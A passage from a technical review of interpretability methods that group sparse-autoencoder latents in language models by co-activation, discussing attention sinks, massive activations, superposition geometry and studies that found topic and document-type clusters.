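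Any pair of directions would give this result, so a method based on energy correlation could put the whole activation space into a single group. Dropping the first 20 tokens lowers the correlation only to 0.22. Adding the token's own vector, in the proportions of Chi and colleagues' untrained model, barely changes it. In trained models the problem is probably worst in the early layers, where Chi and colleagues found that the decline persists. Most models rescale each activation before every layer reads it, which removes much of the difference in length, so the risk is smaller when working with the rescaled vectors.

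### How neighbours come to share content

Many real attention heads give more weight to recent tokens, which also makes neighbouring tokens alike. If a head averages only the last w tokens, the averages at two positions k apart share w − k tokens and have a cosine of 1 − k/w. For w = 20, neighbours have a cosine of 0.95, the same as the correlation of the persistent concept. The cosine reaches zero at a distance of 20 tokens, so the result looks like a feature that lasts for about a sentence.

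Position affects which tokens a head attends to. Song and Zhong separated GPT-2's attention scores into parts due to position and content. In more than 43% of heads, the position part was highest for the token itself at over 80% of positions, and because the scores change smoothly, nearby tokens scored highly too. They argue that this partly explains why so many heads attend locally.

Attention also copies meaningful information between tokens. Suppose a text mentions Monday at token 40 and Paris at token 42, and some heads copy both into the activations of tokens 43 to 80. Latents for the weekday and the city will then be on together across those tokens, and measures of slowness and co-activation would both detect this pattern. But the latents vary together because the heads copied from the same stretch of text, which does not require the model to represent weekdays and cities in one subspace.

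Copying can also link latents that fire on different tokens. Suppose one latent fires on a particular word, at 0.1% of tokens, and a head that attends to the previous token makes a second latent fire one token later. The two never fire on the same token, but with a window of one token on either side, their co-activation ratio is 1/0.003, or about 330. The first latent represents "this token is the word" and the second represents "the previous token was the word". The model needs to keep these distinct and may well store them in different directions.

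Adding layers strengthens the influence of early tokens. With one layer of uniform attention, token 100 averages the first 100 tokens, and each contributes 1%. With two layers, token 1 contributes 5.2%, token 50 contributes 0.7% and token 100 only 0.01%, because an early token also reaches token 100 through every token in between. For rotary encodings, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves, in a simplified two-dimensional case, that attention within one layer weakens with distance. Over several layers, the growing influence of early tokens under the causal mask counteracts this. The opening of a text may therefore contribute to nearly every later activation, creating variation that all the text's tokens share.

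Subtracting the average activation at each position, as in Song and Zhong's decomposition, doesn't remove these effects. Dong and colleagues show that when attention is uniform, the average output over many texts is the same at every position, because each position averages values with the same mean. Subtracting this constant doesn't change how the outputs vary together. The outputs at tokens 99 and 100 of any one text are still averages that share 99 vectors, and those vectors differ from text to text.

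## How do attention sinks and massive activations distort co-variation?

The first token and a few others like it can make unrelated signals look strongly correlated in a corpus of any size. Song and Zhong left the first token out of their analysis.

In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues reported attention sinks, which are tokens that draw attention regardless of their content. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues described massive activations, which are huge values in a few fixed coordinates. Tokens with massive activations, called *spike tokens* below, usually act as sinks too.

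### How a spike forms and becomes a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, which turns its activation towards one particular direction, s.
2. An early feed-forward block amplifies that direction. If h is the activation the block reads, coordinate k of its output is roughly λ_k (s·h)². The factor λ_k is huge for a few coordinates, which share nearly the same s, so they jump together and in nearly fixed ratios.
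3. The block adds these values to the residual stream, and they persist because later blocks add far smaller ones. A late block then cancels them. In Llama 2 7B, the spike appears in layer 2 of 32 and disappears in layer 31.
4. Each block in between reads a rescaled activation. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, two of size 1,000 and the rest of size 1. Rescaling it to length 64 turns the large values into 45 and the others into 0.045, so little remains except the spike.
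5. Spike tokens therefore look almost identical to an attention head. If the head's queries align with that one pattern, it sends most of its attention there whatever the text contains.

In seven models, 98.4–99.9% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so in later positions. Periods and newlines can also produce them in later positions. In early layers, these tokens attend mostly to themselves, like the first token, which has no earlier tokens to attend to.

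### Where the accounts disagree

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also trace the spike to an early layer, but put more emphasis on the rescaling just before the feed-forward block, whose learned factors enlarge the first token far more than the others. When they removed this rescaling, the spike was still there but much smaller. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, a spike still appeared but faded in deeper layers.

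They found such a layer in all ten models they list. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, saw a similar early jump in Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, but in Qwen3.5 and Gemma the largest values built up gradually and often peaked late. The ten models don't include any from Qwen3.5 or Gemma, so the single-layer account probably doesn't hold for every model.

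Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the formula in step 2. The formula assumes that the block's activation function leaves its input almost unchanged, which was approximately true in only one of the six models they checked. They attribute the spike to a single input coordinate, which is coordinate 894 in Llama 3.2 1B. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in that coordinate and values below 2 in absolute value in all the others. Random inputs to the block produced a spike when their largest value was in coordinate 894, but not when it was in the other coordinates tested. Their formula is also quadratic, so both accounts explain why the spike coordinates rise together.

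The accounts also differ on whether sinks need spikes. Shi and colleagues call sinks a downstream consequence of massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that either can occur largely without the other:

| Change to the model or its training | Sink ratio (how common sinks are) | Largest activation | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
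| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra rescaling of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| A learned gate on each attention head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

In a trained model, the spike can still support the sink. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first token received 89% of attention in the layer after the spike. Mao and colleagues cut this to about 46% by setting coordinate 894 to −7.5 or lower. The share stayed near 89% when they set the coordinate to −2.5 or higher, so setting it to zero would not have been enough.

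### How large the spikes are in open models

Chen and colleagues ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 model checkpoints. In 20 of them, some coordinate met the usual definition of a massive activation, which is a value above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median of the same token's activation. These are some of the largest values they list:

| Model | Largest activation | Median size in the same token | Ratio |
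|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (instruction-tuned) | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.9 | 7,200 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.0 | 2,600 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.58 | 2,600 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.2 | 55 |

A model's size alone does not predict its peak. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has about as many total parameters as Qwen3-32B, but its peak is 23 times smaller. The only other matched pair showed the same pattern.

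A researcher cannot reuse one model's list of spike coordinates for another. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. No two shared any of their top three spike coordinates, and the sink's position also varied between seeds. Within one model, the top three stayed the same across ten unrelated passages.

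### How a few tokens make unrelated signals correlate

Suppose two coordinates are independent standard normal signals, except that both equal M at a share p of tokens. Their correlation is then

r = pM² / (1 + pM²)

When M = 100 and one token in 1,000 is a spike, r = 10/11, or about 0.91. Collecting more text does not reduce this correlation, because the share of spike tokens stays the same, whereas it does reduce chance correlations between slow signals. One spike in 10,000 tokens is enough to produce a correlation of 0.5 at M = 100, and one in a million is enough at M = 1,000.

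Energy correlation is much more sensitive to spikes because it squares the signals first. At M = 100, one spike in 50 million tokens is enough to produce an energy correlation of 0.5.

The table applies several measures to this example, and to two independent signals that have no spikes but share a constant offset of 2:

| Measure | Spike of 100 at one token in 1,000 | Constant offset of 2 |
|---|---|---|
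| Correlation | 0.91 | 0 |
| Energy correlation | 0.99998 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw signals | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Rank correlation | 0.003 | 0 |
| Co-activation ratio, for latents that fire on 1% of ordinary tokens | 9 | 1 |

Ordinary correlation already subtracts each signal's mean, which removes any constant offset but barely changes a spike. In the example, the mean is 0.1, so centring turns 100 into 99.9.

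Rank correlation is safe because it treats a spike only as the highest value. On/off measures also ignore the size of a spike, but they still count both latents as firing together there. The last row assumes that both latents fire at every spike token and are otherwise independent. If they fired on 10% of ordinary tokens, the ratio would be only 1.08, but at 0.1% it would be about 250, so on/off measures are much less safe for rare latents.

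The distortion also affects signals outside the spike coordinates. Suppose the spike vector has length 3,000 in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where ordinary activations have variance 1 in every direction. Its projection onto a random direction typically has a magnitude of about 3,000/√2,304, or 62. If one token in 1,000 has the spike, the activations' projections onto two random directions typically have a correlation of about 0.8 or −0.8.

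Spikes have the opposite effect on slowness, because an isolated spike is a sudden jump up and back down. Adding the same spikes to a persistent concept that scores 0.1 would raise its score to about 1.8, close to the score of noise. Slow feature analysis can avoid this by choosing combinations of coordinates that cancel the spike.

The spike coordinates keep nearly fixed ratios to one another, so they vary along a single direction. Grouping two of them is therefore correct, but it is a mistake to present them as a two-dimensional feature.

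### An offset that all tokens share

Massive activations occur at a few tokens, whereas *outlier dimensions* are coordinates that stay unusually large across most tokens. Shi and colleagues credit Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) with first identifying extremely large coordinates in GPT-2, and cite the same paper when warning that a few dominant directions can degrade representations.

A single coordinate with a massive activation can make all tokens look similar. If it equals 30 at every token and the other 2,303 coordinates are independent standard normal values, the cosine similarity between any two tokens is about 0.28. Without that coordinate, the average similarity would be zero.

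A shared offset can also spread over many coordinates. In *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, Tuomi (2026) found that the average activation in Phi-2, a model with 2,560 dimensions, was 33–44% as long as a typical activation. The expected cosine between two otherwise unrelated tokens is roughly the square of that ratio, or 0.11 to 0.19, compared with about ±0.02 for unrelated vectors with no shared offset.

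Subtracting the average activation removes a constant offset, but Tuomi found that the offset depends on the text. The averages for prose and code had a cosine similarity of only 0.76–0.84. If two averages have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the difference between them is 63% as long as either one. Subtracting a single corpus-wide average leaves that difference in place, and it acts as another document-level signal.

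Sinks also affect the tokens that attend to them. A head that gives 90% of its attention to the sink has 10% left for everything else, so all the signals it copies from other tokens shrink together. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe this as gating. Suppose a head copies two independent standard normal signals and gives the sink 90% of its attention at half the tokens and none at the other half. The plain correlation between the copied signals is zero, but their energy correlation is 0.20. Dropping the sink tokens does not remove this effect, because it occurs at the tokens that attend to them.

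### Spikes at periods and newlines

Massive activations at delimiters make the distortion depend on formatting. Documents with lists, code and short paragraphs contain more newlines than long prose, so they may also contain more of these spikes. If so, signals that pick up the spike direction will tend to be strong in the same documents as latents for headings, bullets and indentation.

A latent that marks sink tokens can also fire near one that marks content. Suppose the first latent fires on newlines with massive activations, which make up 1% of tokens, and half of these newlines are followed by a bullet that activates the second latent. With a window of one token on either side, the co-activation ratio is about 33. This ratio isn't evidence that the latents share a subspace, because the first marks a token that serves as a sink and the second marks a list item.

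As with code blocks, subtracting each document's average doesn't solve this.

### What dropping the first token leaves behind

SAE training minimises squared error, so spike tokens have influence far out of proportion to their number. If one token in 1,000 has the activation from step 4, with two coordinates of size 1,000, and the others have 4,096 coordinates of variance 1, spike tokens supply about a third of the total squared length that the SAE must reconstruct.

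Researchers therefore often leave out the first token, or a special marker that opens the text, when they train SAEs. This costs almost no data. Four problems remain:

- Excluding only the special marker misses models that do not use one. Shi and colleagues point out that Qwen3-4B adds no start marker, so its spike falls on whatever token comes first. It is safer to exclude tokens by position.
- Deleting the first token before running the model would not help, because the next token would then become the first and would almost certainly spike. The researcher needs to run the whole text and discard the activation afterwards.
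- Delimiters can still spike. If only one does so in every ten documents of 1,000 tokens, with M = 100, the two coordinates in the example still have a correlation of 0.5.
- A researcher may later apply the SAE to full texts. Since all spike tokens have nearly the same activation, the same latents will tend to fire at each one. The grouping analysis should therefore exclude every token that the training excluded.

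Some researchers discard more. Tuomi's averages leave out the first 16 positions to avoid the sink region. This also reduces the ordinary position effects.

Rescaling every activation to the same length also helps, but only partly. In the step 4 example, if one token in 1,000 is a spike token, rescaling lowers the correlation between the two spike coordinates from 0.999 to 0.67, but their energy correlation is still above 0.999.

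### Why deleting these coordinates changes the model

Trained models use massive activations and offsets. When Shi and colleagues set the largest coordinates of the spike token to zero in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 49.2% on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, and from 86.7% to 29.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-choice science questions. Both results are close to guessing. Masking random coordinates of the same token lowered accuracy to 56.0% on PIQA and 57.5% on ARC-Challenge, so part of the drop comes from masking itself, but masking the largest coordinates was clearly worse on ARC-Challenge.

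Tuomi found that the shared offset in Phi-2 keeps most units in the feed-forward blocks switched off. Removing it at layer 10 increased the number of strongly active units about ninefold and changed the next-token predictions about 24 times as much as an equally large change in a random direction. Most of the causal tests used only Phi-2, although the effect on unit activity also appeared in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

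The model may depend on these values but make little use of how they vary. At layer 16 of Phi-2, Tuomi replaced the massive-activation coordinates with their corpus averages, which raised the prediction loss by 0.086. Removing the shared offset raised it by 0.493.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that training can produce models with few sinks or spikes and no loss in prediction quality. But sinks and spikes cannot simply be removed from a model that already relies on them.

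Researchers who group latents can run the model unchanged and leave the spike tokens out of the statistics. If a group disappears when one token in 1,000 is left out, its co-variation came from those tokens. The group may still describe something real, such as which tokens serve as sinks, but it is not evidence for a multidimensional feature in the rest of the text.

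## Must features that occur together lie in one subspace?

Two latents may still fire together after a researcher has left out the spike tokens, allowed for position and collected enough documents to rule out chance. This may be because the things they represent occur together in text, as French grammar and French place names do. Whether a model would store such features in one subspace depends on how networks arrange their features, and the main theories about this arrangement disagree in some conditions.

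### What it means to share a subspace

Any two directions span a plane, so two latents always lie in some common subspace. The claim that they belong to one multidimensional feature is therefore about how the activations spread over that plane.

Dalili and Mahdavi model an activation as the sum of a few active features plus noise, with a separate subspace for each feature. They require the subspaces to be nearly orthogonal, meaning that |u·v| is at most a small number μ for any unit vectors u and v from different subspaces. In this model, two latents share a subspace if their decoder directions lie in the same feature's subspace. But a two-dimensional feature can span the same plane as two orthogonal one-dimensional features, so the model needs a rule for telling them apart.

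Engels and colleagues provide one. Take the values of a candidate feature only on inputs where it is active, rotate and shift the axes in any way, and split the coordinates into two parts, a and b. The feature is *reducible* if some choice of axes meets at least one of these conditions:

- The parts are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
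- The values fall into two groups that never overlap, and b is constant in one of them. Their example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction.

A feature that meets neither condition is *irreducible*. The weekday circle is one example. Under any rotation of the axes, knowing one coordinate narrows the day to at most two, so the coordinates depend on each other. No line passes through more than two of the seven points. A two-dimensional normal distribution is never irreducible, because some rotation always makes its coordinates independent.

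Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replace the two conditions with scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, and it is zero if the parts are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to a single line, where close means within a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from that line. For an ideal weekday circle, it is 2/7, or 0.29. For seven dog breeds whose directions are at right angles, the corresponding share is 6/7, or 0.86, because each breed's coordinate is zero whenever the text names one of the other six.

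Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents this way. On a combination of the two indices, the groups for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. With a different combination, the months ranked 105th. They don't know why they found so few other interpretable features, and they point out that the test is purely statistical. A high score does not show that the model uses the feature as a unit.

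### Four combinations of firing and geometry

Firing together and sharing a subspace are separate properties, so two latents or projections can have either one without the other:

| Active at the same token | One subspace? | Example | Result of a search for co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More often than chance | Yes | The cosine and sine coordinates of the weekday circle | Correctly grouped |
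| Never | Yes | Latents for Monday and Tuesday | Missed |
| More often than chance | No | Latents for French grammar and French place names | Wrongly grouped |
| Never | No | Latents for Monday and for semicolons in code | Correctly separated |

The third row assumes that the model represents grammar and place names separately, which seems likely because it has to vary one without the other. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues draw the same distinction, warning that raw co-activation mixes latents that jointly represent one structure with latents for concepts that merely appear together.

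No threshold on the same-token co-activation ratio admits the weekday pair without also admitting the French pair, because the weekday pair has a ratio of 0 and the French pair has a ratio of 10.

Searching for latents that exclude each other, as well as those that fire together, would recover the weekdays but also the dog breeds. Seven weekday latents with directions on a circle and seven breed latents with directions at right angles to each other can have exactly the same firing record, with one latent on at a time and every pair at a ratio of 0. No analysis of when latents fire at single tokens can distinguish these two cases.

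On an ideal circle, the decoder directions of neighbouring weekdays have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and those of days three apart have −0.90. A threshold on similarity can still link all seven, because each day connects to the next. If many latents covered a curve finely, each should have a neighbour pointing almost the same way. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for such neighbours in SAEs trained on language models. The nearest neighbours were more similar than random directions, but few were extremely similar. So SAE latents probably don't typically cover curves this finely, though they may for some features.

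### A circle compared with a topic bundle

Let the weekday circle be on at a share p of tokens, as before. Over the seven angles, cos² averages 1/2, cos⁴ averages 3/8 and cos² × sin² averages 1/8. The squared coordinates then have

covariance = p/8 − p²/4

variance = 3p/8 − p²/4

Dividing the first by the second gives (1 − 2p)/(3 − 2p), which is about 0.33 at p = 1%. The score approaches its upper limit of one third as weekdays become rarer, and letting the strength vary between mentions doesn't raise that limit.

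The next table compares the circle with two bundles, which are pairs of signals that share a cause and nothing else:

| Pair of signals | Energy correlation over all tokens | Energy correlation while the shared cause is present | Irreducible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of a weekday circle, on at 1% of tokens | 0.33 | −1 | Yes |
| Two independent normal signals, both on at the same 1% of tokens | 0.33 | 0 | No |
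| Two French latents, each firing on half the tokens of French text (10% of the corpus) | 0.47 | 0 | No |

Energy correlation ranks the French pair above the circle and cannot distinguish the circle from two independent normal signals with a shared switch, because nearly all of the score comes from the signals switching on and off together.

When French makes up 10% of the corpus, the French pair ranks first only if each latent fires on more than about 35% of French tokens. The ranking therefore depends on how often the language latents fire, which is irrelevant to whether they share a subspace.

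Energy correlation may also be a poor fit for high-level features. *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure* (2015) explains that it works well on raw sound and images because their positive and negative values are roughly equivalent. It warns that higher-level features lack this symmetry, so one cannot expect their energy correlations to be meaningful.

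The third column of the table separates the circle from both bundles, which is why Engels and colleagues define reducibility only over inputs where the feature is active. In practice, a researcher does not know when the shared cause is present, so Engels and colleagues skip the tokens where no latent in the group fires. For the French pair, the remaining tokens are split equally between those where only the first latent fires, only the second fires, and both fire. Among these tokens, the two independent latents have a correlation of −0.5, as if they tended to exclude each other, and the separability index is about 0.25 bits instead of zero.

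The mixture index still detects the problem. If all firings are equally strong, a line through two of the three points contains 67% of the data, compared with 29% for the weekday circle. If the latents fire on 2% of French tokens, one line contains 99% of the data.

### How a window changes the sign

Monday and Tuesday, like the topical words "selection" and "design", never share a token but often appear close together. Suppose 1% of a corpus consists of long passages about schedules. The Monday and Tuesday latents each fire on 1% of tokens in those passages and on 0.01% of tokens elsewhere. Within each kind of text, they fire independently, except that they never fire on the same token.

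With a window of 16 tokens on either side:

- The Monday latent fires on 0.02% of tokens.
- The chance that Tuesday fires within the window is 27.5% inside schedule passages, 0.32% elsewhere and 0.59% overall.
- Both events happen at 0.0028% of tokens, compared with the 0.00012% that independence predicts, so the ratio is about 24.

The window turns complete exclusion into strong association for weekday latents and for every other pair of latents that cluster in schedules. A latent for clock times or room numbers with the same firing rates would also have a ratio of 24 with the Monday latent, so the window recovers the missed weekdays along with many latents that don't belong to the circle.

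A window can carry finer information if co-occurrence ratios differ between pairs. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of 20 lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia text. January appeared with February and December more often than with August. When they applied PCA to the twelve columns for the month names, the months formed a circle.

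The circle appeared before any neural network was used, so it was a property of the text. Someone who arranges month latents by windowed co-activation and gets a ring in calendar order may therefore have recovered how people write about months. Finding out whether the model also stores the months on a circle requires looking at its activations.

### Why a network might keep co-occurring features apart

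Researchers use *superposition* to mean the overlap of feature directions in a model with more features than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires that one decoder of a given type can still recover each feature's value to within a set tolerance.

Overlap has a cost. Let features 1 and 2 have values f₁ and f₂ and unit directions whose cosine similarity is c. Reading the activation along the first direction gives

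f₁ + c·f₂

The second term is interference, and its effect depends on whether the features occur together. Suppose the directions are opposite, so c = −1. If only feature 2 is on, the reading for feature 1 is negative, and a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, removes the error. If both features are on with equal strength, they cancel and the model loses both. Opposite directions therefore cause no error for features that never occur together but severe errors for features that always do. Right angles, with c = 0, avoid interference in either case but use up a dimension for each feature.

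In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct synthetic features. When the networks had to fit two pairs of features into two dimensions, and the members of each pair always occurred together, they placed those members at right angles. When the members of a pair never occurred together, the networks placed them in opposite directions.

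The pattern held in a larger network with 10 dimensions and two sets of 10 features, where the features in each set always occurred together. Within each set the directions were nearly orthogonal, so all the overlap was between features from different sets.

With fewer dimensions, co-occurring features moved closer together. Three pairs in two dimensions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. If the features were also common, each pair merged into a single direction, (a + b)/√2, and the network no longer represented the difference between its two features. No pairs merged when features were on for up to about 5% of inputs, and all three merged when features were on for about 25–50%.

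These results suggest that when there is enough room, co-occurrence is a reason to expect features to have directions at right angles. Right angles don't show that two features are separate, because the cosine and sine directions of a circle are also at right angles. But Elhage and colleagues drew the strengths of the features in each co-occurring pair independently, so each pair is reducible by the definition of Engels and colleagues, and a network does not need to treat the two features as one even though they occur together.

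### Why a network might place related features together

Elhage and colleagues used features in small bundles with simple correlations. Real words have much richer correlations, and Prieto and colleagues argue that this can make interference useful. They trained an autoencoder to compress and rebuild their Wikipedia word lists. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so if their directions overlap, the presence of "December" raises the reading for "Christmas" when "Christmas" is likely. When all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel.

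The benefit can be large for rare words. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but it did much better in real passages, where related words such as the band members' surnames also appeared. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test samples that contained "Beatles".

When the network had 1,000 dimensions for the 10,000 words, its directions for the months formed a circle, as the months had in the text. No two of these directions were at right angles, yet a linear decoder recovered which months were present with an R² of 0.98.

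*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) explains where the circle comes from. It starts with word embeddings, vectors that simple models learn from how often words appear near each other. Earlier work had shown that the main directions of these vectors match the leading eigenvectors of a table that compares how often each pair of words occurs together with how often it would by chance.

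Suppose the association between two months depends only on the time between them. Each row of the table for the months is then the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines, which come in pairs, and plotting one member of a pair against the other gives a circle. If the association fades exponentially with a scale of half a year, the pair that completes one cycle per year has nearly four times the variance of the next, so the top two components form a ring when plotted. Phantom waves in drifting activations come from similar mathematics, but here the similarity depends on the calendar instead of token position.

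Karkada and colleagues then deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia table and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the correct order. The researchers attribute this to the many other seasonal words. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more with "August", so a month's co-occurrences with other words still indicate its place in the year. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to restore the order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

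This weakens the case for grouping by pairwise co-activation. In the embeddings, two months are close because they occur with the same other words, whether or not they occur with each other. If language models work the same way, comparing two latents' full co-activation profiles would be more informative than their pairwise co-activation ratio.

The proofs cover word embeddings, which are learned only from co-occurrence. Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in the activations of large language models, but those activations also depend on context. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer, which their theory does not yet explain.

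### What decides between the two

Co-occurring features can end up at right angles or in a shared arrangement, and the experiments suggest several conditions that affect which:

- *How much room there is.* Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 features with circular correlations. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the features formed a circle. With 6 to 10 dimensions they formed opposite pairs, and with 12 each feature had its own dimension.
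- *Whether training penalises large weights.* Filtering out interference requires a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. Projecting onto the main correlations requires a total equal to the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, that is 10,000 against 1,000. In the word experiment, clusters of related words were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but returned at 800 when Prieto and colleagues penalised large weights.
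- *How widely features share the same correlations.* If a few broad patterns, such as the seasons, explain much of how hundreds of words vary, a network can save space by storing the patterns. Separate pairs of co-occurring features offer much smaller savings.
- *How common the features are.* Frequent words can earn a nearly independent dimension, while rare ones such as "Beatles" rely on context. Different groups in one network can therefore have different arrangements. As Prieto and colleagues increased the number of dimensions, the months became orthogonal while the Roman numerals were still in an ordered shape.

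Large language models probably meet several of the conditions for shared arrangements. They have far more features than dimensions, training often includes a penalty on large weights, and a modest number of patterns explains much of the variation in text. But nobody has a formula for when each arrangement occurs, as Prieto and colleagues acknowledge. Their autoencoder also uses the same weights to compress and rebuild its input, unlike a language model.

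A network can also build a circle or a map when nothing in the data is correlated, because it has to compute with the values. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another, showing it each pair of 1,000 cities only once. It learned the cities' coordinates, and a linear probe recovered those of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The intact network was 98% accurate. Accuracy was 93% when only the coordinate subspace was kept and 22% when that subspace was removed. If the two coordinates were independent, the test of Engels and colleagues would count them as two features, although the network needs both to answer.

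Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches the pattern of co-occurrence in the data. If it does not, as with the cities, the network probably learned the shape for a computation. A match does not show that co-occurrence is the whole explanation, because the shape for months matches the pattern in the text and also supports calendar arithmetic in the larger models that Engels and colleagues tested.

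Even if text statistics shape the geometry, the French latents should not form a plane. If French makes up 10% of a corpus and words differ only in their language, every pair of French words co-occurs at 10 times the chance rate, and the theory of Karkada and colleagues places all of them at a single point. A circle requires the association to vary with some distance between words, as it does for months. French grammar and French place names would therefore share at most one direction, the one for French, and their differences could lie in any other directions.

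## What happened when latents were grouped by co-activation?

Researchers have grouped latents by co-activation over windows ranging from a single token to a whole document, and what they found depended largely on the width of the window. Wide windows produced topics and document types, while narrow windows produced variants of a word and, occasionally, ordered sets such as the days of the week.

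### Blocks of 256 tokens recover types of document

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, asked whether latents that fire in the same stretch of text also have similar decoder directions. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large mixed text collection, through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 latents fired in each block of 256 tokens. They scored every pair of latents by how often both fired in the same block, then used the scores to split the latents into clusters they call "lobes".

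When the latents were grouped into two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three lobes, the English lobe mainly split into one for short text, such as chat comments and parliamentary proceedings, and one for scientific papers.

The lobes therefore follow document-level signals, which is almost inevitable with blocks this long. Among the scores tried, the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two on/off signals, matched the decoder directions best. For the two French latents that fire on 2% of French tokens, phi rises from 0.018 at single tokens to 0.26 in blocks of 16 tokens and 0.99 in blocks of 256, because both latents fire at least once in nearly every long French block.

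The lobes also differed in geometry. A classifier predicted a latent's lobe from its decoder direction more accurately than the same classifier did from random directions, by 74 standard deviations. Clusters built from decoder directions alone agreed with the lobes more than shuffled labels did, by 954 standard deviations.

These figures rule out a fluke, but they don't show that each lobe has its own subspace. Suppose the decoder directions of code latents average +0.05 along one fixed direction and those of English latents average −0.05, both with the usual random spread of about ±0.02. That component alone would sort 99% of the latents correctly, although it supplies only about 0.25% of each decoder direction's squared length. The rest of each direction could be completely unrelated to the lobes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why the structure forms.

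### Families of latents for research papers

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured co-activation over an even wider unit, the whole abstract. They trained SAEs on embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts from astronomy and computer science. The embedding model turns each abstract into a single vector, so two latents co-activate when both fire for the same abstract.

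They describe "feature families", each with a parent latent that fires often and several children that fire more rarely. They suggest that the parent represents a broader concept that the children share. For example, a latent for galaxies might have children for spiral and dwarf galaxies.

If the galaxy latent fires on 10% of abstracts, and its children fire only on those abstracts and independently of one another within them, then every pair in the family, whether parent and child or two children, co-activates at ten times the chance rate. The two French latents have the same ratio for the same reason, with French as the parent. O'Neill and colleagues use their SAEs to steer a search engine towards or away from particular concepts, and a map of broad and narrow topics suits that purpose. But a family is not evidence of a shared subspace beyond the parent's own direction.

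### A 16-token window still finds topics

Luo and colleagues used a much narrower window of 16 tokens to study how latents interact in their Persistent SAEs. For each pair of latents, they calculated the co-activation ratio within this window and averaged it over both directions. They defined a latent's partners as the eight latents with the highest ratios. They identified partners on 2,048 documents from the Pile and kept another 512 for evaluation. As a control, they gave each latent eight random latents that matched its partners in firing rate and in λ, the learned memory coefficient.

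Testing on separate documents removes pairs linked only by chance, but not pairs linked by topic, because topics recur across documents.

Latents that co-activated formed topic groups. Luo and colleagues show three from Pythia-160m, about sports, clinical studies and family. Latents in the same group fired near each other far more often than chance, while latents from different groups rarely did. The researchers chose these groups to cover different topics, so they don't show how typical such clearly separated groups are.

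They then tested whether partners follow the subject of a text. Using Gemma 2 2B, they took 256-token segments of MMLU exam questions and followed each with a new document, once on the same subject and once on a different one. When a latent fired in the first segment, its partners were more active in the new document if the subject stayed the same. This difference lasted up to 256 tokens. It was smaller for the latent itself and absent for the matched random latents.

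Memory within the SAE cannot explain a gap this long. Even at λ = 0.92, a latent's state halves about every 8 tokens, so almost nothing remains after 128. The partners must have fired again in the new document. This may also explain why they tracked the subject better than the latent itself did, since a new text on the same subject may not repeat one particular word but will probably use some of eight related words. On this reading, the partners correspond to the vocabulary of a topic, like "selection" and "design" in the debate about evolution.

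### Partners add little to reconstruction

Luo and colleagues also asked whether a latent's past firing helps more if it can draw on related latents. They took an ordinary SAE and corrected its reconstruction at token t using the latents a from τ tokens earlier:

x̂_ctx(t) = x̂(t) + W_dec [w ⊙ a(t−τ) + M a(t−τ)]

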